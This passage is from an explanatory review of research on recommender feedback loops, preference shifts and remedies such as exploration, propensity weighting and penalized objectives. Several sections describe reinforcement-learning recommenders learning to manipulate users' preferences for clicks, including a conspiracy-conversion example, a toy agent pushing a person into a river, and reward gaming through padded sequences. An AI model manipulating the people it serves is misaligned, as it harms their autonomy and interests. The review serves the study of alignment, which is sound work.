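The no-manipulation agent is the closest counterpart to Evans and Kasirzadeh's recommender, because it also earns a reward for every click and plans ahead. It did not drive users to the extremes. Beliefs clustered around −0.5 and 0.25, close to the peaks of the original distribution, and no users remained on the far right. Sparr writes that this agent had no incentive to shift preferences, but its reward gave it the same potential incentive as Evans and Kasirzadeh's recommender, and the different outcome comes from differences in the simulated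 users.

In Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation, a strongly polarized user clicks on up to 75% of articles from their favourite source, so polarizing users makes more clicks available. In Sparr's simulation, the chance of a click depends on the distance between the article and the user's belief, and there are articles near every belief, so an extreme user can provide about as many clicks as a moderate one. The comparison suggests that this kind of tampering requires a simulation to assume both that recommendations change preferences and that some preferences lead to more clicks than others. The evidence is limited because Sparr describes one trained agent for each reward, and trained the no-manipulation agent for 150,000 iterations but the polarization agent for 1,000,000 episodes.

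Sparr also cites a 2021 field experiment by Levy that complicates the rule about opposing content. Exposure to opposing news outlets on Facebook reduced affective polarization, meaning dislike and distrust of the other side. Sparr points out that opposing content could still make people's positions on issues more extreme. "Polarization" in these simulations therefore covers at most one of the two effects.

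### Planning with other models of the user

Later studies have mostly explored other versions of the problem rather than repeating Evans and Kasirzadeh's experiment. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (2024) compares a recommender that plans with a model of how opinions change to one without such a model. In one small network, a radical user never changes their mind, and the recommender must show everyone the same content. The planning recommender did 57% better on its cost measure and shifted opinions 24.9% more on average. It favoured content that matched the radical's views, because drawing the others towards those views made the whole group easier to please. A recommender can therefore benefit from changing people's opinions even when content only attracts users and never repels them. However, the network was designed to bring out the difference between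 the two recommenders.

In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) studied a recommender with an unlimited horizon whose objective rewards engagement but penalizes polarization and large departures from the opinions people would have had without the recommender. They proved that the system remains stable if the weights on these goals meet certain conditions, and showed that it can become unstable if engagement has too much weight. A follow-up, *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), finds that in such cases an optimal recommendation may not exist.

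Deep reinforcement learning can also help outsiders steer users. In *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (2024), the learning agent controls accounts that spread content and uses the platform's recommender to move opinions towards a target, though the recommender itself does not have that objective.

Other researchers train recommenders to change preferences on purpose. In *ProRL*, Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026) train a recommender to find a sequence of items that leads the user towards a target item chosen by the platform. To interest a science-fiction fan in a comedy, for example, it might recommend *WALL-E*, then *Zootopia*, then *The Secret Life of Walter Mitty*. The reward combines the chance that the user accepts each item in the sequence with the increase in their predicted interest in the target.

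At first, ordinary reinforcement learning produced nearly identical sequences of the maximum length for everyone. Each added item raised the reward a little on average, so the recommender learned to lengthen sequences before it learned to choose good items. Hou and colleagues removed the advantage of length by subtracting the average reward per step. Their method then outperformed earlier ones on three real-world datasets.

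The users in these tests come from a model trained on real interaction records, which makes them more realistic than Evans and Kasirzadeh's in one respect. But that model is a recommender, and a "preference shift" is a change in its predictions after the new items are added to the user's history. The calculation also assumes that the user accepts every item in the sequence. A person who watched all three films might be no more interested in comedies than before, even if a recommender would predict otherwise.

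Reported gains from reinforcement learning on a real platform are much smaller than the 23% available in the political example. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live tests at YouTube in which reinforcement learning components changed watch time by less than 1%. These tests measured individual components against a system that was improving, so they don't show what a recommender built entirely with reinforcement learning would achieve.

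## Changing exposure or training data to weaken the loop

A platform can try to weaken the feedback loop without changing its recommender's goal. It can change what users see, for example by adding random items or demoting one kind of content, or it can change how the system learns from their responses. Researchers have tested most of these remedies only in simulation, where success often depends on the same assumptions that produced the problem.

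### Random exploration

Random exploration means sometimes showing items that the recommender doesn't rank highest. When Jiang and colleagues added noise to the Oracle's ranking, large amounts slowed degeneracy but small amounts sped it up.

For example, suppose the Oracle shows one item at each step. The user's interest in A starts at 1 with δ = 0.001, and interest in B starts at 0.9 with δ = 0.01. Without noise, the Oracle always shows A, and interest in A rises by about 0.55 over 1,000 steps. If the system adds a random number between −0.2 and 0.2 to each item's score, it shows B 28% of the time at first. Interest in B overtakes interest in A after about 80 steps on average. The system soon shows only B, and interest in B rises by about 8 over the 1,000 steps.

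Exploration also reduces clicks. At the start of Jiang and colleagues' simulation, the user clicks on about 72% of showings if the system picks the five best-liked of the 100 items, but on only 50% if it picks five at random.

A field experiment on a Chinese short-video platform suggests that exploration can strengthen a real loop too. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe a 2022 campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos urging people to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised these videos' scores for a random tenth of its users, and ended the boost for each user once they had received one of the videos. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Late-night use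 was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had underestimated some users' demand for celebrity content. In their account, responses to the reminders corrected the estimate, and the system then supplied more of what these users wanted. Recommendations did shift towards related categories and stayed there after the campaign. However, over the following eight weeks the share of games rose by 3.9%, and the share of celebrity entertainment by only 0.6%. People who stay up later may also watch different things, which could change the mix without the system having discovered a hidden taste. The random assignment establishes that the boost increased use, but the evidence for the explanation is indirect.

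### A pool that keeps growing

Jiang and colleagues' other remedy is to keep adding items, so that the system doesn't have to show any of them often. Suppose it shows l items per step and no item may appear more than C times. After t steps it has filled lt slots, so by the pigeonhole principle it needs at least lt/C items. If the pool grows more slowly than linearly in t, it will eventually be too small, whatever the value of C.

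Jiang and colleagues go further and claim that, unless the pool grows at least linearly, some item must appear infinitely often. This is true of a fixed pool but not of a slowly growing one. The system could show each new item until the next one arrives and then drop it forever, so every item would appear a finite number of times, although later items would appear more and more times. Slow growth only rules out a fixed limit on how many times each item appears.

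The simulations ran for 10,000 steps with pools of 100 + 5t^η items, showed five items per step, and tracked the largest change in the user's interest in any item.

| Growth η | Items at the end | Average showings per item | Recommenders reported to stop degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 476 | None |
| 0.5 | 600 | 83 | Random; UCB, with a slight upward trend |
| 1 | 50,100 | 1 | Random, UCB and Thompson sampling |

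The Oracle and Optimal Oracle led to degeneracy at every growth rate of the item pool. Interest in the Oracle's top-ranked items soon exceeds 1, while new items start with an interest between −1 and 1 and never displace them. Adding items to the pool helps only if the recommender shows them.

The result for Random at η = 0.5 also depends on when the simulation stopped. Each original item appears about 130 times in 10,000 steps, and that count keeps growing roughly in proportion to √t. Jiang and colleagues' strong theorem implies that interest in an item with a positive δ will eventually become extreme. If the item pool grows linearly, an original item appears only about six times in 10,000 steps and its count grows logarithmically, so further drift is negligible in practice.

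This remedy requires a constant supply of new material. A typical user of the platform that Luo and colleagues studied receives about 400 videos a day. A large video site can supply that many new items, but a film service can't. The remedy also fails if people become attached to categories instead of individual items, because new football videos don't give a football fan new interests. Jiang and colleagues' simulation leaves out this problem because it assumes that interest in one item never affects interest in another.

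### Demotion and slower learning

Kalimeris and colleagues distinguish between removing content for everyone and demoting it for particular users. In their model of preference amplification, removing most of the rare, problematic items only delayed the rise of such items.

Demoting items by a fixed factor has the same weakness. Multiplying the rare items' selection weights by 0.1 has the same effect on their share of recommendations as removing nine-tenths of those items, and the share recovers as the user's vector grows.

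Kalimeris and colleagues therefore suggest slowing the updates to the user's vector. They compared four schedules that change the learning rate every 20 steps. In the table, k is the number of 20-step blocks completed.

| Schedule | Learning rate | Rate in the last block of 200 steps | Sum of rates over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| Fast decay | 1/(1 + k) | 0.10 | 59 |
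| Slow decay | 1/(1 + √k) | 0.25 | 80 |
| Feature-specific | 1/u_i for coordinate i | Depends on the vector | Depends on the vector |

They report that smaller updates weakened both the echo chamber and the filter bubble. Their proof holds for any positive learning rate, so the vector still grows at every step, but its growth can be much slower. If steps are small, the vector's position depends mainly on the sum of the learning rates so far. A slowly decaying rate then takes about 920 steps to reach the point that a constant rate reaches in 200, and a quickly decaying rate takes about 250,000.

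The feature-specific schedule is meant to slow the growth of large coordinates, but as printed it gives a lower rate than the constant schedule only for coordinates above 1. The simulated users start with coordinates between 0 and 0.3, where the rate is at least 3.3. A negative coordinate would make the rate negative and move the vector in the wrong direction.

Slower learning would normally mean poor recommendations for new users and for people whose tastes have changed. This problem can't appear in Kalimeris and colleagues' simulation, because the system's estimate is correct except for drift, so it has nothing useful to learn. The simulation also partly builds in the benefit of slower learning, because its rule ties the user's taste to the system's estimate, and slowing changes in the estimate automatically slows changes in taste. A real person who watched the same kind of video every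 day might keep changing while the system's estimate lagged behind.

Chee and colleagues model users who have an inherent profile that pulls them back, and choose recommendations according to where each user's profile will eventually settle. In a simulation of film recommendations that started from real data, their policies combined clicks and harm reduction better than the alternatives they tested.

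### The Facebook field experiment

Kalimeris and colleagues also tested demotion on Facebook's video recommender. A classifier estimated the probability that a video contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. If such videos made up an average of more than 25% of what a user saw over a week, the system multiplied their scores by 0.1 in that user's later sessions. The experiment lasted three weeks, with 37,000 users in each of the treatment and control groups.

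The two groups saw about the same amount of borderline content at first. The treatment group then saw progressively less than the control group, and the difference was statistically significant. The treatment group's overall interactions with content, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%, but Kalimeris and colleagues give no average or margin of error for this increase.

In the experiment, showing people fewer borderline videos didn't reduce engagement, at least for three weeks. This doesn't show whether their preferences changed, because the treated users may have liked borderline videos as much as before and also enjoyed the replacements. To test for a change in preferences, Facebook could have restored the normal ranking, shown both groups the same random selection of videos, and compared their responses.

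The widening gap in exposure is consistent with the loop having begun to run in reverse, with fewer showings leading to fewer clicks and lower estimates of interest. It could also have widened because users crossed the 25% threshold at different times. The experiment does not test slower learning, because the team considered it infeasible to change a production system's parameters.

### Correcting for what the system chose to show

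Another approach corrects the training data for algorithmic confounding without changing exposure. Suppose 100 people would rate a horror film 5 and another 100 would rate it 1. The recommender shows it to 90 of the fans and 10 of the others. The average recorded rating is 4.6, but the average across all 200 people would be 3.

Inverse propensity weighting divides each rating by the probability that the system would show the film to that person. Each fan who saw it had a 90% chance and counts as 1/0.9 = 1.11 people. Each of the others had a 10% chance and counts as ten. The weighted average is

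(90 × 1.11 × 5 + 10 × 10 × 1) / (90 × 1.11 + 10 × 10) = 3

The correction makes the estimate less stable, because ten people now represent 100. If the others had only a 1% chance of seeing the film, there would be a 37% chance that none of them saw it, and the weighted average would then be 5. If they had no chance of seeing it, weighting could not recover their opinion. A recommender that always shows its top-ranked items gives all other items no chance of being shown, so this method needs some random exploration.

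*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) extends the method to systems that retrain repeatedly. Its algorithm, causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL), estimates how users would rate an item if the system showed it regardless of what it had inferred about their preferences. The system calculates the probability of each recommendation from its previous estimates, so it can record the probabilities needed for the weights.

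Many systems never recommend the same item to someone twice, which reduces its probability to zero after the first showing. CAFL fills this gap with data from the time when the item was still available. Suppose there are N possible user–item pairs and the system picks one new pair per step. At step t, a rating from step s has a relative weight of

w = [(t − s) + (N − t)x] / (N − s), with x = 1/((N − s + 1)P)

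where P was the probability of picking that pair. The number x compares a random pick among the remaining pairs with the system's actual probability. With N = 100, t = 10 and s = 5, a pair that the system was as likely to pick as chance would be has a weight of 1. A pair it was five times as likely to pick has a weight of 0.24, and one it was a fifth as likely to pick has a weight of 4.8.

In a test with 3,000 simulated users and 1,000 items, CAFL reduced the mean squared prediction error from 2.00 to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for the best of the earlier corrections. CAFL also improved accuracy in two other simulations, but training on randomly chosen items usually worked better.

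CAFL had mixed effects on homogenization. It reduced the overlap between users' recommendations in a simulation based on MovieLens data but increased it in a version of Chaney and colleagues' environment. Training on randomly chosen items, which removes the feedback from the training data, also increased the overlap in that environment. Krauth and colleagues conclude that the form of the model and the amount of data can affect homogenization more than feedback does.

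This complicates the claim that algorithmic confounding makes users more alike, but it doesn't directly contradict the original study. Chaney and colleagues compared what users consumed with what they would have consumed under an ideal recommender. The newer study compares what the system recommended with what it would have recommended if its data had come from showing items at random.

CAFL also assumes that a user's response to an item doesn't change over time. If watching horror films gives someone a taste for them, an early rating no longer describes that person. Krauth and colleagues suggest letting preferences vary with time, but their formula doesn't make preferences depend on what the system showed, and they didn't test it. CAFL can therefore correct a system's estimates of stable tastes, but it doesn't protect against echo chambers.

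### Imagining a different history

*Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2022) starts by arguing that recommendations can narrow to a single category. Suppose a system recommends only categories that appear among a user's last m items, and the user always accepts. A category that drops out of those m items can never return, so eventually only one remains. If the user sometimes chooses independently, and might choose any category, every category can return.

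Since a platform can't make people explore, Xu and colleagues simulate exploration inside the recommender. They take the user's real history and alter the latest entry, either by reversing the user's reaction or by replacing the item with a very different one that the user supposedly liked. They then average the predictions:

score = α · (prediction from the real history) + β · (sum of predictions from n altered histories)

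with α + nβ = 1. In their main experiments, α was 0.3 and n was 9, so the altered histories had 70% of the weight. Suppose a fan of action films has a predicted 90% chance of liking another one, but 70% on average under the altered histories. For a documentary, the figures are 60% and 85%. The documentary wins by 77.5% to 76%, although the real history strongly favours the action film.

They added this method to three recommenders and tested it on MovieLens and Amazon records, which they split into three periods. They measured how much the diversity of recommendations changed from the first period to each later one, and treated a smaller change as a sign of a weaker echo chamber. The method reduced the change by 7.2% on average and by 25.4% at best, while accuracy stayed about the same. But in five of the 12 comparisons, the reduction was less than 0.5%. In one pair of tests on MovieLens,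 ordinary propensity weighting worked much better.

These tests don't close the feedback loop, because the later records came from people who never saw the new recommendations. The researchers also ran an interactive simulation with data from a video platform, in which their method increased one recommender's average session from 26 to 54 recommendations. Each simulated user leaves as soon as two consecutive videos share an attribute. This rule directly rewards variety, so the longer sessions are little evidence that real people would stay.

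*Deconfounded Recommendation for Alleviating Bias Amplification* (2021) applies a related causal correction to systems that recommend too many items from whichever group dominates a user's history. It treats the imbalance in the history as a cause of inflated scores and adjusts for it when predicting.

### Diversity-aware ranking

A simpler way to add variety is to rerank the list after the recommender has scored it. One standard method, maximal marginal relevance, fills each place with the item that has the highest value of

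λ · relevance − (1 − λ) · similarity to the closest item already chosen

With λ = 0.7, an item with relevance 0.85 and similarity 0.9 scores 0.325. An item with relevance 0.6 and similarity 0.1 scores 0.39, so it takes the place in the list.

In Xu and colleagues' comparison, this reranking reduced accuracy by about 1% on average and usually did less to keep diversity stable than their own method. The comparison used fixed records, so it couldn't show whether more varied lists would produce more varied training data.

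People may also click less on varied lists. In *Beyond Centralization* (2026), users clicked on 62.07% of recommendations with a diversity-enhanced ranking and 65.37% with the standard one. *Beyond Centralization* proposes letting users choose whether to switch diversity on. This avoids reducing clicks for everyone, but people content with a narrow feed have little reason to do so.

The simulated effects of such remedies also depend on the choice model. Barlacchi and colleagues noted in 2025 that assumptions about how people choose, such as whether they consider all their options, significantly alter predictions about diversity. Their 2026 study found growing concentration on some platforms but tested no remedy. They name designing one as the natural next step.

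### Letting users adjust the system

Users can also correct the recommender directly. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026) gave 51 Americans sliders that showed the political stance and topics of their recommended news and let them change both. Another 51 could only vote articles up or down. In late 2021, each person voted on 30 articles over about an hour.

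The sliders lowered extremeness for some people and raised it for others. Among people whose recommendations started out moderately or highly extreme, those with sliders reduced extremeness by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 2, while those without sliders saw little change. Among people who started with the least extreme news, extremeness rose by 0.15 with sliders and fell by 0.12 without them. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may seek a preferred level of extremeness.

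Political diversity, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.17 with sliders and 0.16 without. Many users moved from one extreme towards the centre but then received mostly centrist articles, so a control that reduces extremeness can still produce a filter bubble. The differences between the two groups are tentative. Each subgroup had only about 17 people per version, and none of the differences met the study's stricter threshold for multiple tests.

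Newer systems use language models to suggest adjustments. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) reports that suggested controls increased clicks on the interface by 3.3% but did not significantly improve the feed on their own. The full system, which also removes and reranks items that match users' recorded dislikes, did improve the feed. Clicks on a control are therefore a poor measure of whether the control has changed the feedback loop.

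Controls also require users to know what they want to change. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) points out that someone may feel that a feed is wrong without knowing which topic to increase or reduce. In two studies of *PILOT* (2025), a system for building feeds on the social network Bluesky, quick reactions helped people steer while browsing, and written rules helped when they already knew what they wanted. Tools for inspecting the system's record helped them understand and correct the preferences it had accumulated.

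## Changing what a long-horizon recommender is rewarded for

Changing exposure or training data doesn't change what the recommender is rewarded for. A system trained to maximize clicks over many steps still earns more reward by changing its users whenever changed users click more, as in Evans and Kasirzadeh's political simulation. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes changing the reward. Before deploying a new recommender, a platform would predict how it would change people's preferences, and would train it with a penalty for changes that depart from a trusted baseline.

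An induced preference shift is the difference between a user's preferences under a recommender and under such a baseline. Suppose a user's interest in cycling rises from 0.5 to 0.8 under the recommender. If it would otherwise have stayed at 0.5, the induced shift is +0.3. If random recommendations would have raised it to 0.9, the shift relative to them is −0.1, meaning the recommender held the interest back.

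### Learning preference dynamics from logged choices

Most of the models described so far use a hand-written rule for how preferences change. Carroll and colleagues instead estimate the change from records of what a platform showed users and what those users chose. They represent a user's preferences at step t by a vector u_t, and the user's engagement with the chosen item x_t by the dot product x_t · u_t.

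The records don't include users' preferences, so a neural network estimates them from each user's history. An assumed choice model turns the estimate into a prediction of the user's next pick, and training adjusts the network to make its predictions match the real picks. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the method simulates a pick from the recommender's list, adds it to the history, updates the estimate and repeats. Another version uses a user's later choices to estimate their initial preferences, then simulates how those preferences would have developed under a different system. Without this step, the forecast would start from preferences that the old recommender had already changed.

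The method needs the choice model because a change in taste and a change in consistency can look the same in the records. Suppose a user starts picking football over news 88% of the time instead of 73%. Under softmax selection, this happens if the user's preferences change so that the gap in utility doubles, or if preferences stay the same and τ, the randomness of choice, halves. When Carroll and colleagues gave the network a somewhat incorrect choice model, its predictions stayed close to the best possible ones, but larger errors made them worse. They suggest using the accuracy of predicted choices to detect a bad model, but this would not help in the football example because both explanations predict the same picks.

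An existing preference can also look new in the records. In Luo and colleagues' account of the bedtime videos, showing people unusual content revealed a demand that the platform had underestimated. A network trained on those records might model that demand as an effect of the videos.

### The penalized objective

Carroll and colleagues don't try to define which changes are bad. They list a few "safe shifts" that they somewhat trust, and treat large departures from them as suspect. One safe shift is no change at all, so that users keep their initial preferences u_0. The other is the change that would occur under random recommendations, u_t^rnd, which they call natural preference shifts. The distance from a safe shift is

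D(u, u^safe) = Σ_t E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe]

This compares how much users value the items they pick with how much they would have valued the same items if their preferences had followed the safe course. The full objective is

Σ_t E[x_t · u_t] − ν₁D(u, u_0) − ν₂D(u, u^rnd)

where the opening sum is ordinary long-term engagement, and ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the two penalties. Substituting the formula for D gives

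Σ_t E[(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) x_t · u_t + ν₁ x_t · u_0 + ν₂ x_t · u_t^rnd]

The penalized recommender therefore maximizes a weighted average of three opinions about the same items. Carroll and colleagues weighted them equally, which corresponds to ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3. (One of their algorithm listings adds the distance instead of subtracting it, which would reward departures, but the text and the final formula are consistent.)

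For example, let preferences and items be directions on a circle, with engagement equal to the cosine of the angle between them. A user starts at 130° and would have drifted to 110° under random recommendations. If a recommender moves the user to 200° and shows an item there, engagement is 1 under the user's current preferences, 0.34 under the initial preferences, and 0 under the random baseline, for a total of 1.34. If the user is instead at 120° and the recommender shows an item there, current engagement is still 1, but the total is 2.97.

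### A test in which manipulation pays

The simulated test used such a circle, divided into 36 bins. At each step, the recommender chose one of six mixes of content, each centred on a different direction. A user picked content of type x with probability proportional to s(x)exp(βx · u), where s(x) is that type's share of the mix and β sets how consistent the user's choices are. Users started with preferences around 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°.

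Consistency depended on where the user's preferences were, with peaks of β = 4 at 270° and β = 1 at 80°. If the mix contained every direction equally, a user at 270° would average an engagement of 0.86 per step, and a user at 80° would average 0.45. A recommender could therefore increase engagement by moving users towards 270°.

The simulated users' preferences changed according to a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own tastes. Users tended to adopt preferences that would make them enjoy the content they expected to see, and they expected the future mix of content to exaggerate the current one. If the current mix was 60% one type and 40% another, they expected 77% and 23%. Repeatedly showing one type of content could therefore shift users' preferences towards it.

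The network learned from 7,500 of 10,000 simulated records, each ten steps long, and the rest were held back to check it. The table shows total engagement per user, measured under three sets of preferences and averaged over 1,000 simulated users. Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders in the top four rows on the true simulated users, and the one in the last row on the network's imitations of them.

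| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Long-horizon, penalized, trained on learned users | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

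The unpenalized long-horizon recommender, trained by reinforcement learning, got the most engagement by concentrating users' preferences in one region far from where they started. The items it led them to pick had negative value by either baseline. The penalty raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05, but the penalized recommender was trained to maximize that sum, so the increase mainly confirms that the training worked. The plots of users' preferences are better evidence, because they show preferences staying closer to both baselines with the penalty.

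The penalty reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, though Carroll and colleagues describe the reduction as slight. The unpenalized myopic system scored higher, at 5.71, so a platform that cared only about engagement would do better to stop planning ahead than to adopt this penalty.

The results also show a weakness in the distance measure. Under the penalized long-horizon recommender, the chosen items were worth 6.21 by users' initial preferences but only 5.28 by the preferences they held when they chose them, so the "distance" from the initial preferences is −0.93. A true distance can't be negative. This one measures how well the chosen items suit the user's initial preferences, and only indirectly measures how far the user has changed. If a user's tastes change for reasons other than the recommender, the objective still rewards the recommender for serving the old ones.

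Training on learned users worked almost as well as training on the true ones, which is encouraging because no platform knows the true rules. But the network underestimated how much damage the unpenalized long-horizon recommender did. Its estimates put the value of that recommender's items at 1.28 measured by the initial preferences and 2.05 measured by the random baseline, when the true values were −0.08 and −1.09. The estimates still ranked this recommender below the penalized one.

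A likely reason for the error is that a manipulative recommender moves users into states that the records seldom cover. Even so, the simulated records were unusually helpful, because half came from a system that chose its mixes at random and half from one that usually showed an even mix of everything. A real platform's records come mostly from personalized feeds.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the environment so that a system trained with reinforcement learning would have an incentive to manipulate users and would learn to do so. The experiment therefore tests whether the penalty works when manipulation increases reward, but does not estimate how often that happens on real platforms.

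### Myopic training as a remedy

A myopic recommender has no incentive to plan changes in its users' preferences. But in this simulation, the unpenalized myopic system still shifted them, and the items users chose were worth only about a third as much under either baseline as under their actual preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), an abstract from an earlier stage of the project, objects to myopic training because it can still shift preferences and because it artificially limits what the system can do.

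*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why earlier papers disagreed about the best horizon. In its main example, a system can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist. The user values the first conspiracy video at −100 and, once converted, each later one at +100. Converting the user gains the system nothing over two steps but 100 over three, so a short horizon removes the incentive. The paper also proves a result for a simple class of models in which a user has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after switching. If the best average reward after the switch is higher than the best available without it, influencing the user always becomes optimal over a long enough horizon.

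A shorter horizon discourages influence that raises reward only later, but it encourages influence that raises reward immediately and does its damage later. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but makes the user trust later recommendations less. A myopic system serves clickbait because it ignores those later losses, which would lead a system with a longer horizon not to. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

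### Removing the incentive

Farquhar and colleagues keep the long horizon but remove the reward for changing users. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate action can easily harm it, and they give political beliefs as a possible example. A path-specific objective counts an action's effects on reward, except those that pass through the delicate part.

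In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still blocking the short way, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way.

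The same calculation removes the gain from tampering in Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation. Showing their strong-left user 11 right-wing articles and then 19 left-wing ones gets more expected clicks than showing only left-wing articles. Scored at the user's original click rates of 10% for right-wing articles and 40% for left-wing ones, that sequence is worth 1.1 + 7.6 = 8.7, compared with 12.0 for left-wing articles throughout, so the recommender gains nothing by choosing it.

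With ν₁ = 1 and ν₂ = 0, Carroll and colleagues' 2022 objective is similar in that it values every item by the user's initial preferences, but users still pick items according to their current ones. The recommender can therefore gain by keeping preferences from changing, so that users keep picking what they initially valued. Carroll and colleagues warn that this term alone would produce a system that tries to keep people static. Farquhar and colleagues instead calculate clicks from the baseline preferences, so the recommender gains nothing by changing preferences or holding them still.

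A recommender with no incentive to shift users' interests may still shift them as a side effect. For example, it may show someone radicalizing content only because that content interests them most at the moment. Farquhar and colleagues' approach is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Their news simulation doesn't meet this condition, because users' interests drift even under random recommendations. Penalizing the shift itself can discourage such side effects, but requires predicting them well.

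Path-specific objectives need a model of the user too. Over more than one step, experiments alone can't identify the effects that bypass preferences, so a designer must simulate how preferences would have developed. In the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues tried simulating preferences under a random recommender, assuming a simple rule for natural drift, and freezing preferences at their starting values. All three methods reduced drift by similar amounts, though the random recommender reduced it slightly more, and each added less than 15% to training time. Rotating learners between groups of users is a rougher version of the same idea, in which the substitute users have a different history.

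### Choosing the baseline

Judging a recommender by a person's initial preferences is easy to define, but it treats all learning as damage. It also favors whatever the person happened to want when measurement began. In Carroll and colleagues' 2024 example, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, a system that serves his initial preferences will keep showing him conspiracies, and will convert him again if he loses interest.

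Maximizing someone's initial preferences can even require changing them. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that maximizes his initial preferences persuades him to become a poet and keeps him at it, although he now values every step at −10.

Random recommendations allow people to change, but they only stand in for the ideal of natural change that Carroll and colleagues described in 2022, in which a user knows all the available content and fully controls what to consume. No such user exists, and a random feed removes the recommender's control without giving it to the user. Someone who would search for chess videos is instead shown whatever is most common in the catalogue. If creators have already adapted to the old recommender, its influence also remains in the catalogue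 and therefore in the baseline.

A random feed can change people's preferences considerably. In the 2022 simulation, it moved preferences from around 130° towards around 80°, where choices were more consistent than average. In Jiang and colleagues' model of growing interest, even random recommendations push interests away from zero. In both cases, a recommender that produced the same drift as the random feed would count as safe. *To Recommend or Not* (2022) identifies the lack of a credible picture of life without recommenders as a general obstacle to measuring their effects.

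In 2024, Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for systems that can change people, and found that each either rewards undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious. Scoring recommendations by the preferences people would have developed without the system still makes the would-be poet miserable. If the system is forbidden to shift people away from those preferences at all, the only acceptable policy is usually to do nothing.

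Their own proposal permits influence only if every version of the person that could result would consider the outcome at least as good as inaction. Bob's case shows how restrictive this is. His original self objects to any conspiracy video and his converted self wants one at every step, so the system is not allowed to act. It is also unclear what inaction would mean for a recommender, since an empty page, a chronological feed and a random feed would all affect people differently.

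### Constraints and simulators built from data

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, consider the 2024 proposal too conservative, because inaction always passes its test. They would let a system improve a person's estimated well-being within limits, including a cap on how far preferences may move from where a baseline policy would have taken them. The right baseline would depend on the context. Unlike a penalty, a cap rules out larger changes no matter how much engagement they would produce.

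Another of their limits requires that the person, looking back with their final preferences, does not reject what happened. Without the cap, a recommender could easily satisfy this limit by changing the person until they approved. Carroll and colleagues had found the same flaw in objectives based on final preferences. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit conflict between short-term wants and longer-term values, which the 2022 method can't distinguish because it infers only the preferences behind immediate choices. They present their framework as a sketch for others to develop, without a simulated test like the one Carroll and colleagues ran. Mariano and Frasca's stability proofs cover a similar penalty but assume a written rule for how opinions change.

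Simulators built from data can test such objectives with less hand-written behaviour. *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) compared recommenders in four simulations, two of which modelled users on data. Each simulated user scored every item separately before receiving any recommendations, to record their initial preferences. Recommenders that got more clicks tended to get a smaller share of them on the user's original favourites. Recommenders that used recent behaviour also changed preferences more, and training on records from a more manipulative recommender generally produced another manipulative one. If that holds on real platforms, the logs needed to learn how preferences change could also pass on the old system's influence.

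Some of what Zhu and colleagues call manipulation doesn't change preferences. One type of recommender learned to place an item beside similar but worse ones, which made users more likely to choose it. A penalty on preference shifts would miss this effect if the choice model accounted for comparisons between listed items. If the choice model left them out, as softmax selection does, the method could wrongly count the extra clicks as a change in taste. Zhu and colleagues recommend limiting manipulation during training, but their experiments only measure it in existing recommenders.

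## The same recommender under different models of preference change

Lankireddy and colleagues distinguish models of changing preferences that adapt an existing theory from models that learn the changes from data. Curmei and colleagues take the first approach, but argue that the theory should rest on psychological experiments. They turned three well-known psychological effects into update rules and ran the same recommenders on users who followed each rule. One, a greedy recommender, always showed the item with the highest predicted rating. It led users under one rule to settle on a single item and users under another to swing between enthusiasm and boredom, but it had no lasting effect on users under the third.

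### Three effects and their equations

In all three models, p_t is the user's preference vector, v_t is the vector of the item shown, and the user's rating is the dot product of these two vectors plus noise. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, is the rate at which preferences change.

Mere exposure is people's tendency to like things more as they become familiar. The rule moves the user part of the way towards whatever the system shows, whether or not they like it:

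p_{t+1} = p_t + γ(v_t − p_t)

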